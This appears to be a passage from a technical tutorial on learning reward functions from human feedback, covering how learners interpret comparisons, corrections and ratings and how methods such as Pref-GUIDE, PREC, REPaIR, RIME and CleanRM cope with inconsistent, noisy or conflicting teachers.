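Here β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option (unrelated to the β in corrective-advice COACH). The teacher chooses at random when β is zero and always picks the best option when β is very high. If an option could stand for several behaviours, as a sentence often can, the formula uses their average reward. The learner calculates the probability of the teacher's actual choice under each reward function it considers possible, and favours the functions that make that choice likely.

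Suppose the dog passes one metre from the flowers and the learner is considering two kinds of owner:

| Walk | Return if the owner cares about the flowers | Return if the owner is in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Two metres from the flowers | 3 | 1 |
| One metre from the flowers | 2 | 2 |
| Right beside the flowers | 0 | 3 |

For a comparison, the options are the two walks shown, and with β = 1 the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. An owner who cares about the flowers picks the two-metre walk over the one-metre walk 73 per cent of the time, and an owner in a hurry does so 27 per cent of the time. If the owner picks the two-metre walk, the odds are therefore 2.7 to 1 that the owner cares about the flowers.

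To interpret a correction, the learner has to guess what else the owner could have said. Suppose it assumes the options were "further away" (the walk at two metres), "closer" (the walk beside the flowers) and nothing (the walk at one metre). An owner who cares about the flowers says "further away" 71 per cent of the time, and one in a hurry 9 per cent of the time, so the odds that the owner cares about the flowers are now 7.8 to 1. The correction is stronger evidence because the owner also turned down a third walk. But if it never occurred to the owner to say "closer", the odds should still be 2.7 to 1, and the learner is too confident. Jeon and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever the learner has to infer the options.

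When a person corrects a robot arm by pushing it, the options are all the pushes the person could have given. The program smoothly bends the rest of the planned movement to pass through the new position, keeping the same start and end, and treats the result as the behaviour the person chose. When a teacher points out the best part of a walk, the options are all stretches of that length. Praise means the robot's behaviour was at least as good as the behaviour the teacher expected, and blame means the expected behaviour would have been better. The formula can therefore combine all these signals, but only if the designer knows what the teacher expected or could have said.

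### Which form teaches most

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the same formula to study how far each kind of feedback can narrow down the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never makes mistakes, so every piece of feedback rules out some sets of weights. They prove that unlimited comparisons leave fewer possible sets of weights than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

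The proof works because each of the other signals amounts to a comparison. A correction ranks one walk above another from the same starting point, a demonstration means that one walk is at least as good as every alternative from its start, and an emergency stop means that halting is better than carrying on. Comparisons can also rank two bad walks, or walks with different starting points. The proof assumes that at least one of these extra comparisons adds information. If every walk in the yard begins at the same tile, unlimited corrections reveal as much as unlimited comparisons.

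In a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most after five pieces of feedback, because each one ruled out many alternatives. Comparisons caught up after about 15 to 20. But a learner can behave perfectly without knowing the exact weights. If demonstrations have shown the dog the best step from every tile, it gains nothing in this yard from knowing which of two bad walks is worse, although that might help it in a different yard. Larian and colleagues also show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave questions unanswered that matter in another.

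Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. The two kinds based on descriptions generally trained the best learners, though demonstrations did better in one swimming task. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons in every type of environment. Descriptions were also more robust when the researchers added noise.

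However, a program generated all this feedback from the true reward. To simulate descriptions, it sorted individual steps into 10,000 groups of similar steps and gave each group's average reward, while its ratings and comparisons covered segments of up to 50 steps. Few people could describe a task in such detail, so the result is better evidence for the value of detailed information than for the value of sentences like "spilling is bad". Combining all six kinds of feedback worked as well as the best single kind in one environment, but no better than average in another.

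Naming the action worked better than judging it in a trial with people. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) had 20 people help a simulated car that must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Ten could approve or disapprove of its last action, and ten could recommend "left" or "right" for the next one. People could stop when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

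The people who recommended actions were about twice as accurate and gave advice on more than twice as many steps. They also used almost twice the share of their opportunities to give advice, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance. Both groups were equally content with how long they had spent, so the figures don't show that people enjoyed giving advice more when they could name actions.

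Bignold and colleagues think that much of the difference in accuracy comes from delay. People had half a second to respond to each step. A late "left" was usually still right, because the car has to accelerate in the same direction for many steps. A late "wrong" could be applied to a different action, because an untrained car keeps changing what it does. The researchers had also explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand. The trial shows that people who know the right action should be allowed to name it, but it gives little evidence about teachers who don't know it.

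### When a correction names the action

"Left" told the car exactly what to do because it was one of the available actions, but it gives the dog on the lawn only a direction. In Li and colleagues' terms, a correction names the right action when only one action remains in the acceptable set. If there are only two possible actions and one must be right, even "wrong" is enough to identify the right one.

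Several corrections together can also identify an action that the teacher doesn't know. Suppose the right heading is one of 128 whole-number values. A dog that always tries the middle of the remaining range needs at most seven corrections to find it, while one that hears only "right" or "wrong" may need 127 rejections. The owner does have to judge the direction correctly every time.

For some tasks, a teacher can't tell which way to correct the learner without already knowing the right action. A driver can feel a car drifting to the right without knowing the ideal steering angle. But in billiards, a shot that misses by ten degrees and one that misses by nine both pocket nothing, so the results don't show which was closer. A teacher who says "clockwise" has to have a particular shot in mind and is revealing only part of it, as the program that gave the cues in *CueLearner* did.

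Someone teaching a robot to backflip can see that it should jump higher, but that corrects the result without specifying the forces at its joints. Li and colleagues mention an extension of corrective-advice COACH in which teachers correct the robot's state instead of its action. The teacher can then say "higher", but a program still has to work out which forces will make the robot jump higher.

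## Judgements that change

An owner may praise the dog for a detour in the first week and scold it for the same detour in the third. This is *inconsistency*, which means different judgements of the same behaviour, by one teacher at different times or by different teachers. An *error* is a judgement that goes against the teacher's own aim. Scolding the dog for the detour was not an error, because by the third week the dog could do better. Errors can also be consistent, as when the owner who misremembered the routine praised the same wrong move every time.

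A designer can detect inconsistency by asking the teacher the same question twice. Detecting an error is harder, because the designer has to know what the teacher wanted. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a user study in which five volunteers compared pairs of robot clips with each clip's official score displayed above it. For some pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower score because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The volunteers largely agreed with each other, and their choices were errors only if the robot was meant to maximize its score rather than move well.

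Judgements can vary because the teacher's standard changes, the teacher gets tired, the order or wording of the questions affects the answers, or different teachers want different things. The marks alone are rarely enough to identify the cause.

### Moving standards

MacGlashan and colleagues found that people training a virtual dog may praise a step after bad behaviour and punish the same step after better behaviour. Judgements also change when developers grade the output of language models. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift and compares it to instructors revising a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong. The researchers doubt that a longer session would settle the criteria, because people adapt them to the outputs they are reading. If the model changes, earlier grades may no longer reflect what people want.

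People can also score the same thing differently at different times. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, but one human-written idea appeared in both rounds without warning. Its average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be due to chance. Individual scores changed much more, in both directions, and were so unsteady that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would be good evidence that a particular person had changed their mind. The importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed much the same.

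Zhang and colleagues also tuned a program to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. Those ideas scored higher, but the improvement vanished once they adjusted for the change in scores for the repeated idea. That change was uncertain, so the tuning may still have helped a little, but the higher scores were not good evidence that it had. A designer can run the same check with a robot by showing the teacher a few old clips again. If the teacher now gives those clips lower marks, the teacher has probably become stricter.

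### Tired teachers

People give a lot of feedback early in training and very little later, according to earlier research cited by Li, Dibeklioglu and colleagues in their study of TAMER with 561 people. Teachers may raise their standards and stop commenting on actions the learner has mastered, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that fatigue could also explain the drop. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the share of feedback that is praise also tends to fall, though people praise more when they notice the learner improving. A designer therefore can't assume either satisfaction or boredom when a teacher stops giving feedback.

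Fatigue is easier to identify when the questions have known answers. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) analysed a dataset of small photographs labelled by people. They found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. The researchers were looking for such people, so the result shows that large declines happen but not that they are common. They also cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning.

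Without known answers, a designer has to look for indirect signs. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement between the three fell most steeply, although one of them showed only a weak trend. Long runs are a less useful sign when the learner is improving, because a learner that takes ten good steps in a row should get ten identical marks.

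### Order, wording and circles

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique* and most of the other methods so far, the teacher always judges whether the last action was good. When people judge richer material, its wording also affects their judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a person who rated how harmful requests to a language model were, giving 100 out of 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. People rated three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, and the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. With so few pairs, that figure may not apply to other requests.

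The order of the questions can matter too. A passable walk may look good after a trip through the flowers and poor after a perfect walk. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists several reasons for such effects, including changes in effort and the influence of examples people have already seen. But in the study of research ideas, neither the position of the repeated idea nor the quality of the ideas before it significantly affected its score.

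Context can also make preferences circular, like those of the owner who preferred walk A to B for speed, B to C for tidiness and C to A for quiet. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports hundreds of such circles, built from ratings of language-model answers by, for example, comparing one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. The ratings show that the conditions for a circle are easy to find, but not how often people would actually choose in a circle.

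A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose three owners rank the walks as follows:

| Owner | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a circle known as the *Condorcet paradox*. Three items have six possible rankings, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates that a circle appears about 6 per cent of the time if the share of people holding each ranking is random. The paper also proves, under further assumptions about how people rank, that the chance of at least one circle approaches certainty as the number of items grows.

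The same thing can happen within one judge. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains circles in a language model's choices as the result of mixing several coherent rankings. Likewise, an owner who cares about speed on weekdays and flowers at weekends can produce a circle by answering some questions on each kind of day. Before a designer treats a circle as a mistake, it is worth checking whether it also appears in one person's answers from a single session.

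### How often people agree

Agreement is high when the question is factual. In *StrideWorld* (2026), people judged whether two routes through a computer-generated scene ended at the same place. Pairs of raters agreed 92 per cent of the time, and 95 of 100 repeated judgements were identical.

Judging how well a robot moves is harder. In a study in *FARPLS* (2024), 42 people compared videos of a robot arm picking up and placing objects, and unknowingly judged ten of the pairs twice. Those who saw only the two videos repeated their choice 79 per cent of the time on average. The rest used an interface that pointed out key moments, such as collisions, and suggested a break after an inconsistent answer. They repeated their choice 89 per cent of the time but took 39 per cent longer. They were not significantly more confident, so a teacher's confidence may be a poor guide to their consistency. The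 aids may have made people more consistent by steering them all towards the features the designers chose to highlight.

Averaging over several people can make ratings of such videos very reliable. In *BOT-Scale*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate 800 robot-arm videos. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the scores reflect only differences between the videos and 0 if they reflect only differences between raters and noise. It was 0.95 for the average of all eight raters, which by the usual formula corresponds to about 0.71 for one rater. The videos included both failures and successes, so some of the agreement was easy to reach.

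People are less consistent about language-model answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent). The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), one person unknowingly scored some texts twice, giving the same score 54 per cent of the time and a score within one point 86 per cent.

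Experts also disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent, so the experts got about 43 per cent of the way from chance to full agreement. They agreed most about law and least about the arts. The paper treats 71.4 per cent as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these judgements, but a model that predicts the majority's choice could exceed it. All three experts agreed on 58 per cent of the pairs, so a typical expert was on the majority's side about 86 per cent of the time, counting their own vote.

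These figures don't show how much of the disagreement comes from different aims. Someone who has a fixed preference about every pair but gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time will repeat their answer in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$ = 68 per cent of cases, the rate in the three-day test. Two people with identical preferences and the same error rate would also agree 68 per cent of the time. Disagreement is evidence of different aims only if people disagree with each other more than they disagree with themselves, and a designer has to ask the same person the same question again to find out.

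### Comparing marks within five seconds

A designer who has a long recording of marks can reduce the effect of a teacher's changing standard by comparing only marks given close together. Ji and Chen (2025) tried this in *Pref-GUIDE*, using GUIDE's recordings of 50 people's marks in the bowling game, the maze treasure hunt and the maze chase, all of which used images as input.

Ji and Chen used an image-recognition program to find moments that looked alike. In the maze games, near-identical moments at least 100 steps apart often had very different marks, though the pattern was weaker in bowling. They suggest that people praised exploration at first and later expected the learner to head for its goal. The recordings fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because fatigue would also make the marks inconsistent. Some moments may also have differed in ways the images didn't show, such as whether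 the learner had already searched a corner and found it empty.

GUIDE is trained by regression to predict the marks, so conflicting marks for similar behaviour train it towards conflicting predictions. Pref-GUIDE assumes that a person's standard hardly changes within five seconds. It compares every pair of the ten marks in each five-second window, which gives 45 comparisons, and treats the moment with the higher mark as the preferred one. Two marks that differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale count as a tie.

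On a scale from −1 to +1, for example, two marks that differ by less than 0.1 count as a tie. If someone marks three moments 0.2, 0.25 and 0.6, the first two tie and the third ranks above both. If the same person is stricter later and gives −0.3, −0.25 and 0.1, the comparisons are the same. The program then trains a separate Bradley–Terry reward model for each person.

In a second version, all 50 reward models vote on pairs of moments from everyone's recordings. The program averages and rescales the votes to get a label between 0 and 1, so a pair that splits the models evenly counts as close to a tie. A new reward model then learns from these labels. After the people finished marking, the learners trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game.

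The single-teacher version beat regression in all three games when Ji and Chen used only the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than regression in the treasure game. The researchers attribute this to noise and bias in the less reliable teachers' marks. Short windows can correct for a standard that changes slowly, but if a teacher moves the pointer carelessly, ten marks produce 45 unreliable comparisons.

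The version with voting did best in every game, and about as well with all 50 people as with the top 15. In both maze games, it also beat a reward that experts had written using distances and the area explored; bowling had no expert-written reward. In further tests with the top 15, the single-teacher version did worse without the short windows or without ties. Compared with voting, training one reward model on everybody's data at once worked better in bowling but worse in the maze games.

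The reward models of the 15 people with the lowest test scores supplied about 30 per cent of the winning votes, in line with those people's share of the group, so they matched the majority about as often as everyone else's. This suggests that much of the variation between people was noise around shared preferences, which is plausible here because everyone was helping the learner towards the same goal.

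### When averaging hides a conflict

Voting is harder to justify when people want different things. Suppose ten neighbours share the job of training the dog. Six care most about the flowers and four are usually in a hurry. They score three walks out of ten:

| Walk | Score from the six who care about flowers | Score from the four in a hurry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round by the path | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
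| Along the edge of the flowerbed | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Straight through the garden | 1 | 9 | 4.2 |

If the designer averages the scores, the dog walks along the edge, which is nobody's first choice. If the designer pools comparisons instead, the path beats each of the other walks by six votes to four. The dog then takes the path, and the four in a hurry get a walk they rate at 2. With a separate reward model and policy for each group, all ten would get a walk they rate at 9.

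The program can't detect this opportunity from the pooled comparisons, which would look the same if all ten neighbours slightly preferred the path and each chose it 60 per cent of the time. In that case, averaging would be right, and more answers would give a better estimate of what everyone wants. With two groups, more answers only make the estimate of the 60–40 split more precise. Asking each neighbour the same question again would distinguish the two cases, because people with firm but different aims would repeat their choices.

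Separate policies are possible only if the dog knows whom it is walking for. If all ten neighbours watch the same walk, they need a compromise, and the edge of the flowerbed may be the best one. To find the best compromise, the designer needs to know how strongly the neighbours feel as well as which walk they prefer.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. Their program, PREC, sorts users into a few groups based on their marks of good or bad. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's marks, then retrains each model mainly on its group's marks, and repeats both steps. Every user also has a small influence on the other groups' models, so that a small group's model doesn't rely too heavily on a handful of marks. A few policies are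 also easier to test for safety, which matters for products such as powered exoskeletons.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 simulated users, who gave different weights to qualities such as stability and energy use. Each user marked only 50 or 100 segments. The researchers measured the users' average satisfaction, the average among the least satisfied 30 per cent, and the geometric mean, which falls sharply if anyone is very dissatisfied. In the yard, the path would score 6.2 for average satisfaction and 2 for the least satisfied 30 per cent, while separate policies would score 9 on both.

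With three or five groups, PREC did better on all three measures than a single pooled model or a separate model for each user. The pooled model had to fit conflicting marks, and the separate models had too few marks to learn from. The advantage largely remained when the researchers changed 16 or 28 per cent of the marks. But every simulated user had fixed aims, so the test doesn't show whether PREC could tell a person with unusual aims from one whose standards had changed.

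Other results favour separating groups too. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, raised accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent by learning separate rewards for groups with different preferences. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Their test contained no noise, which is the most favourable case for separation. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, also got better results after grouping people with similar preferences, using real people's judgements of text summaries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that conflicting preferences within a crowd may explain why methods designed for one teacher had trouble with crowdsourced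 comparisons in control tasks.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that both sides of this dispute assume people have preferences that can be averaged or separated. One person in their data rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the program's greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these the content gave people no real basis for a preference. In another 14, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, depending on which aspect of the answer they noticed. Grouping people by such scores would treat accidental answers as if they reflected people's values.

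People can disagree consistently without having different aims. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they may be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues say the designer should then clarify the question before training a model for each person.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that it pushed the results in one direction. This is their answer to defenders of averaging, who say that a better model of noise could handle the inconsistency or that the inconsistent raters were just not paying attention. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Some of the link between inconsistency and lower scores could come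 from the scale itself, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore also remove people who sincerely see less harm, and the researchers leave open whether it would lead to a better reward model.

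## Wrong judgements and how learners cope with them

An owner who wants the dog to keep to the path may mistakenly choose a walk through the flowers because they misread the clip, pressed the wrong button or remembered only how the walk ended. Learners can cope with many such errors, but which method works depends on when the owner makes them.

### Simulated teachers with known faults

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated teachers because a real person's aim is hard to know. Each simulated teacher compares two segments of the learner's behaviour using the task's written reward function, which the learner never sees, so researchers know which answers are wrong. They can also test a new algorithm without recruiting anyone.

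The basic teacher always prefers the segment with the higher total reward. The other five each depart from it in one way:

| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs more often when the segments are close |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the right one is |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a segment |
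| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither segment earns enough reward |
| Undecided | Calls a tie if the two totals are nearly equal |

A single formula covers the stochastic and myopic teachers:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta S_1}}{e^{\beta S_1} + e^{\beta S_2}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t.$$

$H$ is the number of steps in a segment, and β sets how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the higher score $S$. The stochastic teacher has β = 1 and γ = 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

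The myopic teacher always picks the walk with the higher score, but its γ of 0.9 reduces the weight of earlier steps instead of later ones. Suppose the dog tramples a flowerbed on the first step of one eleven-step walk, for a penalty of 4, and clips the edge of a bed on the last step of another, for a penalty of 2. The first walk scores $-4 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about −1.4, and the second scores −2, so the teacher prefers the walk in which the dog did more damage.

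Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method with these teachers, using two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from correct answers but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. On the harder walking task, learners did better with a teacher that skipped questions or declared ties than with one that always named the better segment. Letting people answer "neither" or "about the same" may therefore not impair learning.

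Researchers still use these teachers. In their 2026 study of groups of users, Kim and colleagues adapted them to label single segments good or bad by comparing each segment's score with a threshold instead of with another segment's score.

### Why random errors average out

Suppose a teacher would prefer walk A to walk B with probability $p$, but flips each answer with probability ε. The learner then sees A preferred with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. With $p$ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, that is 74 per cent. The walks look closer in quality than they are, but A is still preferred more often than B, as it would be for any ε below one half, so the learner ranks them correctly given enough answers.

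Errors increase the number of answers the learner needs. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the distance between the teacher's rate of preferring one walk and 50 per cent by $1-2\varepsilon$, so telling two similar walks apart takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many answers. The learner needs about 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10 per cent, 6 times at 30 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, the answers carry no information.

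A designer who knows ε can correct for the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for language models that learn directly from comparisons. If $L$ is the usual loss for the teacher's answer and $L'$ is the loss for the opposite answer, the program minimises

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 0.1 this is $1.125L - 0.125L'$. Its average over the random flips equals the loss with correct answers. The formula removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost information, so the learner still needs the extra answers. It also assumes that every question has the same error rate.

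That assumption fails for an owner who mistakes a bed of seedlings for bare soil. Suppose the owner misjudges 70 per cent of the dog's walks across the seedlings and 5 per cent of its other walks. If one walk in twenty crosses the seedlings, the overall error rate is only about 8 per cent, but the dog will still learn to trample them.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a formula. If a teacher misjudges a case with probability $\rho$, the expected loss for that case is $1-\rho$ times the loss for the right label plus $\rho$ times the loss for the wrong one. The right label has 19 times the weight of the wrong one for ordinary walks, but the wrong label has more than twice the weight of the right one for walks across the seedlings. More marks from this owner would only make the dog surer that the seedlings are safe to walk on.

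### Checking marks against results

If the learner can measure its final success, it can use that to check the teacher. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, developed a method called REPaIR for this situation. It estimates separately for each state and action which marks are wrong. They give the example of a person who doesn't understand a robot's joint limits and gives bad feedback only near them.

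A simulated robot had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then declare the task finished. It earned 100 points for finishing correctly, lost 10 for finishing wrongly and lost 1 for every other step, so the best possible total was 94. A program also marked each action as good or bad, and the researchers made its marks wrong in randomly chosen states.

For each pair of action and mark, REPaIR records the highest total reward of any attempt that included the pair. It rescales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled total is the trust score for a mark of praise, and one minus that total is the score for a mark of blame. REPaIR keeps marks whose scores are high enough, reverses those whose scores are very low, and discards the rest.

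Suppose the recorded totals run from −16 to 94, and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.85. An action that was part of a perfect attempt gets a rescaled total of 1, so REPaIR keeps praise for it and turns blame into praise. An action whose best attempt earned 40 gets 0.51, so REPaIR ignores both praise and blame for it.

The researchers added REPaIR to policy shaping, the method behind Advise, and to two methods based on TAMER. They compared each combination with the original method at ten fixed levels of trust in the teacher. When 40 per cent of states received correct feedback, policy shaping did significantly better with REPaIR than at any of the ten levels. When all the feedback was correct, the two TAMER-based methods did significantly worse with REPaIR than at five or six of the ten levels.

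One possible reason is that REPaIR can't recognise small mistakes. If the robot puts an extra object in a bin and takes it out again, it can still finish with 92. REPaIR then gives the blame for the extra object a trust of 0.02 and turns it into praise, even though the blame was correct.

In a test on a real robot arm, a camera system gave feedback as the arm reached for a cup, but the arm sometimes blocked the camera's view. The robot collected more reward with REPaIR than without it, though with five runs per method, the difference could easily be due to chance.

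REPaIR needs a correct reward, even if it arrives only at the end. A gripper can provide one by detecting whether it is holding a cup, but for a backflip or a well-folded shirt, the teacher's judgement may be the only measure of success.

### Discarding surprising answers

A program that has no measure of success can still check each answer against the others. Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions, so an answer that contradicts the reward model's prediction is suspect. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to add a filter to PEBBLE.

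The filter measures each answer's surprise as $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model assigned to the teacher's choice. The surprise is 0.11 if that probability was 90 per cent and 2.3 if it was 10 per cent. Suppose that none of the answers RIME trusted in its last update had a surprise above 0.2, so the model assigned each of them a probability of at least 82 per cent. The opposite answer would then have had a probability of at most 18 per cent and a surprise of at least 1.7.

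RIME sets its limit near that value and adds a margin, because new behaviour can make correct answers surprising too. The margin shrinks as training goes on. RIME learns from the answers below the limit and ignores most of those above it. It reverses the rest, whose surprise exceeds 6.9 because the model assigned them a probability below one in a thousand, and learns from the reversed answers.

A reward model that starts out wrong could reject the answers that would correct it, so Cheng and colleagues first train it to predict the temporary reward that PEBBLE uses for exploration. With 30 per cent of answers flipped, a simulated walking robot had an average return of 741 with the full method and 457 without this initial training.

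Across five error rates of up to 30 per cent, a simulated arm pressed a button in an average of 86 per cent of attempts with RIME and 50 per cent with PEBBLE, although the two methods did equally well on a running robot. RIME still needed more answers when more of them were wrong. With 30 per cent of answers wrong, doubling the comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raised the arm's success rate from 39 to 80 per cent. A task with a hammer used 80,000 comparisons at that error rate. A person would need between 67 and 111 hours to judge them all, at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported.

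RIME assumes that correct answers are the ones that fit the general pattern. The owner misjudges most walks across the seedlings, so the correct answers about those walks are the exceptions, and the filter is likely to discard or reverse them.

### A few trusted answers

A designer generally can't tell from the marks alone how often the teacher is wrong. If an owner approves 60 per cent of a certain kind of walk, perhaps 60 per cent of those walks are good and the owner never errs, or perhaps all of them are good and the owner wrongly rejects 40 per cent. To tell these cases apart, the designer needs some marks known to be right, for example from an expert who carefully checks a small sample.

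Pan and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of the training data as trusted labels for answers by language models. They used these labels to estimate two error rates for every other answer. The rate μ is the chance that the teacher marks a good answer as bad, and ν is the chance that the teacher marks a bad answer as good.

A neural network first guesses the two rates. CleanRM then corrects each mark $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, to

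$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}.$$

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a mark of good becomes 1.17 and a mark of bad becomes −0.5. The teacher marks a good answer good 90 per cent of the time and bad 10 per cent of the time, so its average value is 1. A bad answer is marked good 30 per cent of the time and bad 70 per cent, so its average value is 0.

CleanRM checks its estimated error rates by comparing the corrected marks with trusted marks given to answers with similar content, and it adjusts the rates until the marks agree. It then trains the reward model with a loss that applies the same kind of correction.

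Tests of CleanRM used three sets of human or machine ratings, with added errors whose rate varied from answer to answer. On the hardest set, a reward model trained without correction predicted the test labels worse than guessing their average. CleanRM explained 34 per cent of the variation in those labels, compared with 29 per cent for the best of 20 other correction methods. When it used a single error rate for all answers, CleanRM explained only 10 per cent, so most of its advantage came from estimating the rate for each answer.

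The correction requires μ and ν to add up to less than 1, so the teacher must be more likely to approve of a good answer than of a similar bad one. An owner who misjudges walks across the seedlings most of the time breaks this condition. The trusted labels must also be free of the same mistake. If the expert too takes the seedlings for bare soil, CleanRM will find no error to correct.

### Several teachers and one vote

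Another option is to ask several teachers and take the majority judgement. Suppose three teachers judge a walk independently, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If the three are always right or wrong together, for example because they all read the same misleading instructions, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as one teacher. If each independent teacher is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting makes things worse, because the majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

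A simple majority also gives a careless teacher as much influence as a careful one. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, describe a system that learns whom to trust. Each teacher says whether the learner's last action was the best one available. The system keeps a running total of evidence for each teacher, $a$, and evidence against them, $d$, and calculates

$$\text{trust} = \frac{a+1}{a+d+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{a+d+2}.$$

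A new teacher starts with a trust of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1. Suppose Dana has 8 units of evidence in her favour and none against, while Eli and Fay each have 5 in their favour and 3 against. Dana's trust is then 0.9, and Eli and Fay each have a trust of 0.6. The dog takes a step, and Dana calls it good while Eli and Fay call it bad.

The system combines their answers in two ways. The first is to multiply probabilities. If the step is good, Dana is right and the others are wrong, which has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If it is bad, Dana is wrong and the others are right, which has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. Assuming that good and bad were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the step is good is 80 per cent. The second is a weighted vote, in which Dana has 0.9 of the 2.1 units of trust, or 43 per cent.

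Multiplication is more accurate when the trust scores are reliable, but voting is safer early in training, when they aren't. The system therefore weights the vote by the teachers' average uncertainty, here 0.2, and gives the rest of the weight to the multiplied probabilities. The result is $0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 43$, or about 73 per cent, so the dog gets a positive reward although most of the teachers called the step bad.

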